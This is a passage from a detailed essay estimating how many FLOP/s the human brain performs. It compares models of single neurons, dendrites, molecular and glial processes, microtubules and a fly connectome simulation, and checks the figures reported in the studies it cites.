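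Beniaguev and colleagues concluded that cortical networks are deeper and potentially more powerful than their wiring suggests. ELSC, their research centre in Jerusalem, equated one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 point neurons in its *In the Spotlight*, but left open which of the neuron's capabilities the brain uses. A network with seven layers of 128 channels has 896 units, which fits the upper figure. But those units are not much like neurons, because each one in the first layer takes 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds and so has about 45,000 weights, several times the number of synapses on a typical neuron.

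### From one cell to the whole brain

Carlsmith worked out how much computation the seven-layer network needs for each millisecond of simulated time, and the lead author told him that the result looked about right:

first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million multiply-adds

other six layers: 6 × 128 channels × 35 time steps × 128 channels ≈ 3.4 million multiply-adds

The total is roughly 10^7 multiply-adds per millisecond, or 10^10 per second. A multiply-add is two FLOPs, so one cell needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and 10^11 such cells need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is one of the few figures for hidden computation that come from an experiment, though the experiment was simulated.

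Most human neurons, however, are small cells in the cerebellum, very different from layer 5 pyramidal cells. Leaving out the cerebellum reduces the neuron count from 86 billion to about 17 billion, nearly all in the cortex, and the total computation to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That estimate is still high, since layer 5 cells are among the largest in the cortex.

A bigger problem is that this type of network does a lot of arithmetic even when the neuron is simple. The network for the point neuron multiplied 100 inputs at each of 80 time steps by a weight, which takes 8,000 multiply-adds, or 16,000 FLOPs, per millisecond. A direct simulation of a point neuron takes between 5 and 13 FLOPs per millisecond. The network needs over a thousand times more because it has no memory, so every millisecond it has to process the last 80 milliseconds of input again. A direct simulation stores only the voltage,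 which decays over time.

For the same reason, a network's depth is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Removing the neuron's NMDA currents reduced the network needed to imitate it from seven layers to one. But a single layer that read 35 milliseconds of input into 128 units would still need 5.7 million multiply-adds per millisecond, more than half as many as the seven-layer network. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would seem to need about 10^21 FLOP/s, even without NMDA currents.

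Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound. They had tried only two kinds of network, thought a smaller one probably existed, and released their data so others could look for it. They also pointed out that their network already ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it imitated.

### The same cell at a thousandth of the cost

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a much smaller model. It has a set of memory units, each a number that fades at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates the memories based on their current values and the new input. A final step computes the voltage and the chance of a spike from the memories. Because the memories retain information about past input, the model doesn't have to process that input again.

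Their most efficient version also copies the shape of the dendrites. It adds up the inputs to each of 45 branches, then passes only the 45 sums to the small network. With 15 memory units and 5,329 trainable parameters, it slightly outperformed the seven-layer network, which has about 10 million parameters. Its AUC was 0.9915, and its typical error in voltage was 0.66 millivolts, compared with 0.71 for the seven-layer network.

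A point neuron trained on the same data did much worse, with an AUC of 0.912 and an error of 2.29 millivolts. Spieler and colleagues needed between 10 and 20 memory units for accurate predictions, and the fit became much worse when they removed the hidden layer. So the simulated cell does more than add up its inputs, but predicting its output doesn't take seven layers.

Spieler and colleagues give operation counts only on a graph. The estimate that follows is not theirs, and simply multiplies out the sizes they published. The model has 45 branches with 65 synapses each, or 2,925 in all. Updating a fading trace of the input at each synapse and adding it to the branch's total takes about 4 FLOPs, which makes 11,700. The small network takes 60 numbers, 45 branch sums and 15 memories, through 30 hidden units to 15 outputs:

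2 × (60 × 30 + 30 × 15) = 4,500 FLOPs

The memories and the output add a few hundred FLOPs, bringing the total to about 16,500 per millisecond, or 1.7 × 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. The table compares this with other models of a neuron, first assuming that all 10^11 neurons in the brain are of this kind, then counting only the 17 billion outside the cerebellum.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per cell | 10^11 cells | 17 billion cells |
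|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich's two equations | 1.3 × 10^4 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^17 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory, 45 branches | 1.7 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^20 |

A better program could reduce the computation further. Most of the 16,500 FLOPs are used for the traces at individual synapses. These traces all fade at the same rate and each branch adds them up, so a program could keep one trace per branch and change it only when a spike arrives. That would leave about 5,000 FLOPs per millisecond, or roughly 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 17 billion cells. This is just inside the range Carlsmith considers plausible, but well above his central figure of 10^15. It doesn't include the computation needed for learning.

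Both models may still have missed the effects of local sodium spikes in the dendrites. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, studied a simulated pyramidal cell from CA1, part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. A simple two-layer model explained 96 per cent of the variation in voltage at the cell body, about as much as far more elaborate networks. But its errors were largest at high voltages, close to the point where the cell fires. These errors came from the local sodium spikes, which cause only small bumps in voltage at the cell body but strongly influence when the cell fires. A score of the same kind as AUC could not detect whether these bumps were present, because the vast majority of milliseconds contain no spike, and those milliseconds dominate the score. In Beniaguev and colleagues' data,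 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds contained no spike.

In this CA1 cell, the NMDA currents were easy to model. With the dendritic sodium channels blocked, one nonlinear step applied to the sum of all the inputs was nearly enough, whereas in the layer 5 cell the NMDA currents had raised the number of layers needed from one to seven. The sodium channels' own contribution was hard to predict, and no model with two or more layers explained as much as 70 per cent of it. Adding layers didn't help much with the sodium spikes, but giving each part of the model its own changing internal state did, which also worked for Spieler and colleagues. Which mechanism is difficult to model evidently depends on the cell, its inputs and the type of model.

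The target, a detailed simulation, is itself a simplified model of a neuron. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, did not think it obvious that such simulations capture everything a neuron does. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't yet record the full pattern of inputs to a living neuron's synapses.

### What the shape of a tree allows

Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Many dendritic operations amount to adding up a group of inputs and applying a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to the sum. Each input feeds into one branch of a tree, and the branches merge on the way to the cell body, so there can't be more places to apply such a function than there are inputs.

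Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He allows one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function, which is more than some of them need. The point neuron adds everything up and applies one function. The other version has ten branches, each of which applies a function to 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results:

point neuron: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

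ten branches: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The branches add 11 per cent to the computation. Even in the extreme case, with as many functions as inputs, the computation would rise only about elevenfold. It could grow much more if every branch received every input, as the units in a fully connected network do, but a dendritic tree has no room for so many connections.

Spieler and colleagues' work on the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron supports this picture. Summing the inputs on each branch first made the model about seven times smaller with no loss of accuracy. Its predictions became worse when the grouping ignored which inputs were neighbours on the simulated dendrite. The seven-layer network had no such grouping built in and had to learn from examples which inputs belonged together.

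Carlsmith acknowledges a weak point in this argument. It compares two models that both process all 1,000 inputs at every time step, while his own estimate counts an input only when a spike arrives. At one spike per second each, 1,000 synapses receive an average of one spike per millisecond. The point neuron then needs 11 FLOPs per millisecond, one for the spike and ten for the function at the cell body. If the branches have to apply their functions every millisecond whether or not a spike has arrived, the total rises to 121 FLOPs with ten branches, 1,111 with a hundred and 11,011 with a thousand. The difference between the models grows from 11 per cent to a factor of eleven, about a hundred or about a thousand.

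A program might avoid this by updating a branch only when it receives a spike. That is easy if the branch's state fades in a regular way, and harder if NMDA currents in neighbouring branches keep affecting one another between spikes. The computation needed also depends on how many branches act separately. Several experts Carlsmith consulted expected that modelling a handful would be enough, and one recalled an estimate of about five. Spikes that travel backwards through the dendrites are another complication, because they carry signals from the cell body to every branch. Druckmann was sceptical of the whole argument, though others found it persuasive.

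### Imitating a neuron and doing its work

The target for both networks was a rat neuron, and human neurons may be more complex. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, compared simulations of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. They trained networks of one fixed design, with three layers of 128 channels, to imitate each cell, and converted the AUC into a score called the Functional Complexity Index:

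FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

A cell scores 0 if the network imitates it with an AUC of 0.999, and 1 if the AUC is 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. The lowest human score, 0.31, was above the highest rat score, 0.25. An earlier version of the work, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2025), attributed the difference mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to the density and nonlinearity of the NMDA receptors.

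The index measures how badly a particular network fails, and it cannot be converted into a number of operations. Every cell, rat or human, was modeled with a network of the same depth and width. The released files take up about 59 megabytes per network, which is some 15 million weights at four bytes each. Human cells scored higher because the network's average error was about 0.006 in AUC for them and 0.003 for rat cells. The score doesn't show how much larger a network would have to be to close that gap, which would also depend on the network's design. The layer 5 cell, for example, seemed very complex when modeled by a network without memory, but much less so when the network had memory. Aizenbud and colleagues' result is still a reason to expect that an accurate model of a human neuron needs more computation than the table gives for a rat's, by an unknown factor.

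A neuron can't necessarily do everything that a network imitating it can do, just as a hurricane can't do everything that the supercomputer modelling it can. According to Beniaguev and colleagues, a neuron can learn only by changing weights in the first layer of its equivalent network, because the other layers represent the physics of the cell and stay fixed. They proposed testing whether a layer 5 neuron could be taught to recognise handwritten digits, which a seven-layer network can easily do. Success would be powerful evidence that single cells compute far more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a cortical neuron could do it.

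Artificial versions of the neuron can learn surprisingly hard tasks. A single Expressive Leaky Memory neuron learned to tell whether a path connects two dots in a 128-by-128-pixel image, which it received one pixel at a time. It was right 77 per cent of the time, while some much larger networks failed to learn the task at all. But Spieler and colleagues used about 100,000 parameters for this, roughly twenty times as many as they needed to imitate the layer 5 cell, and a training method that few people think the brain could use. They warned against drawing conclusions about living neurons from the result.

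Better connections between neurons can also compensate for less complexity inside them. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, built networks of these artificial neurons to recognise spoken digits and hand gestures. In some networks, each neuron received related inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies, and in others it received a random selection. Related inputs helped a great deal when the neurons had few memory units. With many memory units, the advantage disappeared for the digits and shrank for the gestures. If brains work similarly, complex dendrites could be useful to an animal but unnecessary in a machine whose simpler units have suitable connections.

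In a few cases, researchers think they know what a complicated dendrite is for. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and its dendrites and cell body seem to do a calculation using logarithms, multiplication and addition. The biophysics is intricate, but a program could do the calculation directly in a few steps.

### Dendrites in living mice

Dendritic branches that act independently in a simulation with random inputs may not do so in a working brain. Two groups published relevant recordings in 2026, both made with voltage imaging. In this method, a fluorescent molecule in the cell membrane changes brightness with the voltage, so a microscope can track the voltage in the cell body and its dendrites.

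*Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026), a news report, describes work by Noguchi and colleagues on CA3, another part of the hippocampus. Mice moved through a virtual environment and received water rewards at certain places. The researchers recorded place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular location. When the rewards moved, the dendrites kept information about the old sites, and those far from the cell body changed more slowly than those close to it. When the whole environment changed, the far dendrites responded to the new locations first, and the cell body responded later.

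In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues recorded pyramidal cells in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex, in the area that handles signals from the whiskers. They recorded three to five branches of a cell at once and found that the voltages mostly rose and fell together. In awake mice, the voltages in branches more than 300 micrometres apart had a correlation of 0.50. Recording noise would have limited the correlation to about 0.85 even for identical voltages. Under anaesthesia, the correlation was 0.73, and the limit was 0.94.

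They did see brief local spikes confined to a single branch, but only about three a minute in awake mice, compared with 77 a minute that spread into the dendrites from the cell body. None of the local spikes caused the cell to fire. In an earlier study that Carlsmith cites, by contrast, dendrites produced spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies did. That study suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the brain's energy use.

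The branches may still be able to act separately despite the shared voltage. Wong-Campos and colleagues had also given the cells a light-sensitive channel, and when they shone light on one branch, its voltage changed much more than that of the others. They concluded that the branches' voltages change together mainly because the branches receive similar inputs. Neighbouring cells in the same area of a rat's brain show a similar correlation, even though they share no membrane.

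That makes the two results easier to reconcile. The whisker mice were sitting quietly or anaesthetised, while the mice in the virtual environment were learning where to find water, a task in which the inputs to different branches may well have differed. The cells were also of different types and from different regions, and the studies measured different things. A moment-to-moment correlation of 0.50 is quite compatible with two branches preferring different places, especially if the preference shows only in occasional events. Wong-Campos and colleagues did not claim that their findings would hold in other brain states or other kinds of neuron.

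The hippocampal result may not require any computing in the dendrites. CA3 neurons connect heavily to one another, and Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not part of the study, told Mesa that some of the seemingly independent activity in a dendrite might come from the surrounding network. If other cells have already learned the new location, a dendrite that receives their signals will reflect it before its own cell body does. Attila Losonczy, one of the study's investigators, said his group was still trying to work out the mechanism.

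The cortical recordings favour a low estimate of how much a neuron computes. If the branches of a resting cortical cell mostly share one voltage, a model with very few separate parts may predict its firing well. Noguchi and colleagues' findings would require more parts, and perhaps a separate learning rule for distant branches. But in Carlsmith's example, each additional branch adds 11 FLOPs per update. A cell updated every millisecond would need nearly a million branches to reach 10^10 FLOP/s, far more than its number of synapses.

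Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 operations per second also implies roughly ten billion per second for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The total based on the seven-layer network, which appeared five years later, is similar, but the two estimates don't confirm each other because Dettmers's also covers chemical processes inside the cell, while the network imitates only the electrical behaviour of one simulated neuron. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron reproduces that behaviour with less than 1 per cent of Dettmers's operations per neuron. Unless real dendrites are far more complicated than the simulated ones, nearly all of his total would have to come from the chemical processes.

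## Computation by molecules, glia and chemical signals

A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules of some 10,000 kinds, according to *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (Thagard, 2002). For chemistry to supply nearly all of the 10^21 operations per second that Dettmers estimates, each protein molecule in a neuron would need to contribute about ten useful operations per second.

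### Proteins as processors

Many proteins work as switches. One enzyme turns the protein on or off by attaching a phosphate group, and another reverses the change by removing it. A single active enzyme can switch hundreds of molecules at the next stage, so a weak signal at the cell's surface can set off a large response inside. Networks of such reactions can compute. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that chemical reactions can in principle imitate any neural network. *Molecular computation in neurons* (Bhalla, 2014) describes an enormous and mostly hidden layer of molecular computation that helps determine whether a cell stores a trace of a particular pattern of input. In some models, for example, the reactions in a dendrite respond strongly only when inputs arrive along it in the right order.

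What reactions can compute in principle says nothing about how much they compute per second. Thagard tried to estimate that by counting every protein in the brain as a processor. He multiplied a billion proteins per cell by 100 billion neurons and printed the result as 10^17, but the product is 10^20. He then supposed that one hormone-releasing neuron might influence a million others, and multiplied by that million:

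as printed: 10^17 × 10^6 = 10^23 calculations per second

corrected: 10^20 × 10^6 = 10^26 calculations per second

Carlsmith lists Thagard's estimate as 10^21, which matches neither total.

A bigger problem than the slip is that none of the numbers multiplied is a rate. Multiplying proteins by connections gives calculations per second only if every protein does one calculation each second for every neuron that a hormone reaches. Hormones don't act on each protein separately, and their effects can take far longer than a second. The protein count isn't specific to neurons either. The liver also has more than 100 billion cells, so the same multiplication would give it about as much computing power as the brain. Thagard did not think livers have mental properties, and he doubted whether every protein should count as a processor. His firmer conclusion was that the brain has more computing elements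 than neurons.

Carlsmith reports that Bhalla's own figure is about 10^6 chemical computations per second in each neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^17 per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. At that rate, the average protein contributes to one computation roughly every 17 minutes. One chemical computation might take many FLOPs to reproduce, but each would have to take about 10,000 to support Dettmers's total.

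Others defend the importance of molecules without relying on a count. In *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, Kirkpatrick (2025) argues that neurons do more complex things than transistors and that machines will need a new kind of computing to replicate people. The low estimates already allow for neurons being more complex than transistors, because even a simple model of a neuron takes thousands of FLOPs per second, and a circuit that performs one FLOP contains thousands of transistors.

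### What leaves the cell

Under Carlsmith's rule that only the signals between cells count, a program can leave out a lot of chemistry, such as the reactions that repair membranes or break down sugar. It can also replace a network of reactions with a simple formula for its net effect, if one exists.

Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted argued that a neuron handles too little information to need much computation. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, would take in 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second if the timing of each spike mattered to the millisecond. It might send out about 10 bits per second.

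But a short answer can take a very long calculation. RSA-240 is a 240-digit number, or about 800 bits, made by multiplying two primes. A neuron with 1,000 synapses could receive that many bits in less than a tenth of a second. Finding the two primes took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core running at 2.1 billion cycles per second, or some 6 × 10^19 cycles. The argument from limited information also fails when applied to a whole person. The neuroscientist Markus Meister estimated that various human movements carry 10 to 40 bits of information per second, but few people would conclude that the brain producing those movements hardly computes.

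The factoring example proves only that a small output can't by itself rule out a large hidden calculation, since neurons show no sign of factoring large numbers. A simple model that predicted a living neuron's signals would be much better evidence against such a calculation, provided the test ran long enough for the cell's chemistry to have an effect. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron doesn't provide that evidence because it reproduced the output of a simulated cell, which had ion channels but no changing proteins or genes. The test therefore left out any calculation those molecules do.

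### How often slow chemistry needs updating

Speed gives a more useful limit. Bhalla puts many chemical computations at synapses on a scale of seconds, and biologists call gene activation rapid if it happens within minutes. If a quantity takes seconds to change, a program doesn't have to recalculate it every millisecond.

Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids, of more than a hundred kinds, that neurons release into the space around them. A neurotransmitter crosses a gap of 20 nanometres, while a neuropeptide can persist for minutes and reach receptors hundreds of micrometres away. Neurons release neuropeptides rarely. At one type of nerve ending, it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet, and cells that produce the peptide oxytocin release about one packet every few seconds. Neuropeptides matter to behaviour, since chemicals of this kind can change how whole circuits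 respond. Researchers have measured such signalling across the nervous system of a small worm.

Suppose a program tracks the concentrations of 100 neuropeptides around every neuron and uses ten FLOPs to update each one once a second:

10^11 neurons × 100 peptides × 10 FLOPs × 1 update per second = 10^14 FLOP/s

This is a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate. Updating every millisecond would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times more, but diffusion is slow enough to make that unnecessary. Neighbouring neurons also have similar concentrations, so a program that tracked concentrations by region would need even less computation. Inside synapses, updating ten chemical variables once a second instead of 100 times would likewise cut the total to between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

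Slow processes could still require a lot of computation if there are enough of them. Adam Marblestone, one of Carlsmith's advisers, found it hard to rule out that the brain has that many. If a program tracked all 10,000 kinds of protein in every neuron, with each kind affected by ten others, and used ten FLOPs per interaction, it would need 10^17 FLOP/s even at one update per second. If every kind affected every other, it would need 10^20 FLOP/s. So the argument that slow processes add little computation depends on each molecule interacting with only a few others, or on most interactions being irrelevant to the signals that leave the cell.

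Slow changes can also depend on fast events. Whether a synapse strengthens for hours may depend on which of two neurons fired first, even if they fired only a few milliseconds apart. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies small circuits, told Carlsmith that fast and slow processes constantly interact, and that the usual division between them partly reflects what experimenters can measure and compute. A program could handle many such cases by updating the slow variable whenever a spike arrives. Spikes reach synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times each second, so ten FLOPs per update would add 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

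### Memory stored inside cells

A process that changes slowly can still store information well. Randy Gallistel, a psychologist, has long argued that neurons store memories in their molecules and not mainly in the strengths of their synapses. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, sets out several objections to the usual view. Cells continually replace the molecules that make up a synapse, so it is unclear how a synapse could hold a memory for years. Some experiments have separated changes in synapses from changes in what an animal remembers. It is also hard to see how a synaptic weight could record a quantity, such as the length of a delay, in a form that other processes can read. The proposed alternatives include RNA, chemical tags called methyl groups on DNA, and tags on the histone proteins that DNA wraps around.

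Gallistel also estimated that computing with spikes uses about 13 orders of magnitude more energy than computing with molecules inside a cell. If he is right, neurons have enough energy for a vast number of molecular operations, but that is not evidence that they perform them.

If single-celled organisms can learn, at least some memories need no synapses. In the 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber trained *Paramecium*, a microbe that eats bacteria. On every third trial, she coated a wire with bacteria and dipped it into the culture for 15 seconds. After training, more of the microbes clung to a clean wire than before. A group exposed only to clean wires showed no such change. She later found that the effect could last 12 hours.

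Critics thought leftover bacteria around the wire might attract the microbes. Two of them found that vigorously stirring the culture after training abolished the response. Gershman and colleagues reply that stirring also spreads food throughout the dish, so the wire no longer predicts where the food is. They add that animals lose conditioned responses in similar circumstances. The result fits both explanations. Gelber's best evidence against the bacterial explanation is that the trained microbes did not approach the wire in the dark, even though any chemical traces should still have been there. Gershman and colleagues find her case convincing, though they acknowledge that nobody knows which molecules would hold the memory.

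Evidence from nervous systems is also suggestive. In eyeblink conditioning, an animal learns to blink at a set delay after a signal, and recent work implies that Purkinje cells in the cerebellum store this delay internally. In rats, learning to fear something changed the methylation of 9.2 per cent of genes in the hippocampus. RNA from trained sea slugs made untrained ones more sensitive to touch, partly by making their sensory neurons easier to excite. But the rat and sea-slug results are both compatible with the best-established theory, which is that changes to DNA and histones help a cell make the proteins its synapses need but don't store the memory themselves.

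If Gallistel is right, the brain might need much more memory than the usual estimates allow, but not necessarily many more operations. A delay of up to one second, recorded to the nearest millisecond, takes only ten bits. Methylation could hold far more. The human genome has about 28 million sites where it commonly occurs. At one bit per site, 10^11 neurons could store about 3 × 10^18 bits. That is roughly 600 to 6,000 times the capacity of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which hold about 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 bits at 4.7 bits each. The methylation figure is an upper limit, and the true capacity for memories must be much smaller, because the state of most sites helps to maintain the cell's identity as a neuron.

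Using this information would still be slow, because a methyl group affects a cell mainly by changing how much of some protein it makes, which takes minutes. If a program read every site once every ten minutes, at one operation each, it would perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second. The computer running it might need thousands of times more memory, but its processing speed could stay within the range of the usual estimates.

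### Astrocytes

Astrocytes are star-shaped glial cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. One astrocyte can reach more than a million synapses. When a synapse is active, calcium rises in the branch around it, and the astrocyte may release chemicals that change how the synapse works. The fastest calcium responses begin about 120 milliseconds after the neurons' activity, while others take seconds or longer.

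In zebrafish, astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions are having no effect, and then trigger a change in behaviour. Keeping a running total like this takes very few operations.

In *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023) propose that astrocytes could greatly increase the number of memories a network of neurons can store. Their model is an associative memory, a network that restores a complete stored pattern when given part of it. It has N neurons, a synapse between every pair (N^2 in total), and an astrocyte branch at each synapse. The strengths of the calcium flows between branches store the memories, and these flows let a synapse respond to the activity of neurons it doesn't connect. The number of patterns the model can store grows in proportion to N^3, compared with N in the classic design, the Hopfield network.

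In simulations, the network stored 25 small photographs and correctly retrieved the four that the researchers tested. A second version, trained by a standard machine-learning method, restored pictures that were missing about 40 per cent of their pixels. No experiment has yet shown that real astrocytes store memories in this way. The model predicts that stopping calcium from spreading inside astrocytes would badly impair recall.

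A network of 1,000 neurons with a million synapses, about as many as one astrocyte can reach, could store on the order of 10^9 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 10^12 bits. It would need 10^12 adjustable flows between the astrocyte's branches, because each of the million branches must connect separately to all the others. That is about one bit per adjustable number, the same as in a Hopfield network. The astrocyte therefore adds many places to store information without using any of them more efficiently. Kozachkov and colleagues express the advantage as memories per "compute unit" and count a branch as one unit however many connections it has.

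They acknowledge that real branches may not connect so fully, and estimate that a network of N neurons with r connections per branch can store about rN patterns. With ten connections per branch, the 1,000 neurons would store about 10,000 patterns instead of a billion.

In this model, extra memory also means extra operations, because every flow affects the calcium level at each update. If every synapse in the brain has one branch, and a program updates each branch once a second with two FLOPs per connection, the totals are:

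| Connections per branch | FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^16 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^21 |

Astrocytes' slowness doesn't make their estimated computation small, since the average synapse receives a spike only about once a second. The estimate depends almost entirely on the number of connections, which nobody has measured. A cell would need an extraordinary amount of machinery to maintain a million separately adjustable routes from every branch. If calcium just diffuses to neighbouring branches, a few connections are enough to describe its spread.

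A dense network can also be simple to compute. Kozachkov and colleagues describe a version in which all the flows have the same strength. A program can then add up the signals from a million branches once and give every branch the same total, which takes about a million additions instead of 10^12. The output of this version approximates self-attention, the operation that relates each part of a text to the others in transformers, the networks behind current language models.

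Glia use little energy, which suggests that they play a modest role in computation. By one estimate, a non-neuronal brain cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Konrad Kording thought that including glia would at most double the computation required, a small change compared with the other uncertainties. Energy use needn't rise with computation, but it would be odd for neurons to use nearly all of the brain's energy if glia did most of its computing.

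### Electric fields and electrical junctions

Active neurons create weak electric fields that can affect other cells without a synapse. In one experiment, researchers cut a piece of hippocampus in two, and a slow wave of activity still crossed from one half to the other. The wave stopped crossing when they cancelled the electric field. In another experiment, fields that changed a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts shifted the timing of its spikes. But a resting neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire, and in a living brain, other signals constantly arriving may swamp such small effects. Researchers don't yet know whether healthy brains use them.

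Fields spread through space, so a program would divide the brain into small cubes and calculate the field in each. A brain of 1.3 litres contains about 1.3 × 10^9 cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide. At 100 FLOPs per cube per millisecond, the calculation takes about 10^14 FLOP/s. Using cubes a tenth as wide multiplies their number by a thousand and raises the total to about 10^17 FLOP/s. The larger cubes may well be enough, because each field comes from many cells and acts on many others.

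Unlike slow chemical signals, electrical junctions pass current directly between two neurons, continuously and within a fraction of a millisecond. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, told Carlsmith that a program can therefore model each junction as a connection that updates at every time step. If the brain had one junction for every hundred ordinary synapses, updating them 1,000 times a second at one FLOP each would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The junctions are thought to be rare, but updating them this often can still take as much computation as all the spikes.

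### Microtubules

The highest estimates include computation in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that give cells their shape and serve as tracks for moving material. They are made of a protein called tubulin. The proposal is that each tubulin switches between several states depending on the states of its six neighbours, so patterns travel along the tube. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* describes a simulation of this in which each step takes a few nanoseconds, and suggests that such switching could raise the brain's capacity far above 10^18 synaptic operations per second. Even that figure assumes that every synapse switches 1,000 times a second.

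The physicist Jack Tuszynski (2006) put the storage in one microtubule at about 100 kilobytes, and in one neuron's microtubules at about a gigabyte. He assumed ten billion neurons and a change of state about every nanosecond:

10^9 bytes × 10^10 neurons × 10^9 changes per second = 10^28 FLOP/s

Carlsmith lists this estimate as 10^21, but Tuszynski's printed total is ten million times higher. His multiplication is correct, but he counts every change in every byte as a useful operation. Molecules in any warm liquid move and change shape within nanoseconds, and few of those changes compute anything. Tuszynski's evidence for a link to the neuron's signals was a simulation in which the tails of tubulin molecules affected nearby ions and responded to them. One source of the states he counted was the breakdown of GTP, a molecule that cells use as fuel, but Georgiev argues in *Revisiting the microtubule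 based quantum models of mind* that the GTP bound to tubulin cannot power computation in stable microtubules.

In *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that tubulins can enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two shapes, and that many of them share a single coherent state. This state would then collapse by a new physical process, which they considered essential to consciousness. The coherence would have to last for milliseconds or longer to influence a neuron, but contact with surrounding molecules tends to destroy it.

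In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such a state in a microtubule would survive for only about 10^-13 seconds. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied that he had analysed a different arrangement, with the superposed charges much too far apart. They calculated a lifetime of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, which is still too short. They argued that ordered water and other protection around the microtubule could extend the lifetime to between 10 and 100 milliseconds, but nobody has measured coherence that long in a living neuron.

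Two experiments published in 2024 have renewed interest in the idea. Khan and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that the rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, as Penrose and Hameroff's theory predicts, but the drug could also cause this delay by altering the cell's scaffolding and transport, without any quantum computing. Babcock and colleagues found that light-absorbing parts of tubulin can emit ultraviolet light collectively, which is a quantum effect. However, the emission ends far too quickly to be the millisecond-long state that the theory requires, and it involves no calculation.

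Proof that neurons sustain a lasting quantum state would not show how many FLOP/s the brain performs. Quantum computers have a large known advantage only on particular problems, such as factoring numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has identified an everyday human ability that depends on solving such a problem.

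## Tests on animals whose wiring is fully mapped

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, which researchers trace in electron-microscope images. Complete maps exist for the fruit fly and the worm *C. elegans*, and researchers can use them to test for hidden computation without first settling what each molecule or dendrite does. A modeller can connect simple neurons according to the map, leave out peptides, glia and the shape of the dendrites, and compare the model's behaviour with the animal's. If the two match, the omitted biology has little effect on the behaviour tested. If they differ, the model is missing something, though that may be only the right parameter values.

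### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fly's brain. Each neuron is treated as a single point and follows the same equations, with a voltage that leaks back towards its resting level between incoming spikes. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses on the map multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the neurotransmitter that the sending neuron probably uses. The voltage per synapse is the only free parameter, and the researchers set it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis for feeding.

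A model like this needs about ten FLOPs per neuron at each step and takes 10,000 steps per simulated second, or 10^5 FLOP/s per neuron. Dettmers's total implies 10^10 FLOP/s per human neuron. If fly neurons did even roughly as much computation, the model would leave out nearly all of the computation in a fly's brain.

To test the model, Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which light would activate one chosen type of neuron, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. They compared the results for 106 cell types with the model's predictions. Of the 11 types that the model predicted would lift the proboscis, 10 did, and of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was right about 101 types, or 95 per cent, but predicting "no" every time would have been right about 92. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers tested, 91 per cent were correct, but without these 106 the figure was 84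 per cent. The company Eon Systems, in a statement reposted by Human Progress, gives the model's accuracy as 95 per cent, which matches only the result for the 106 cell types.

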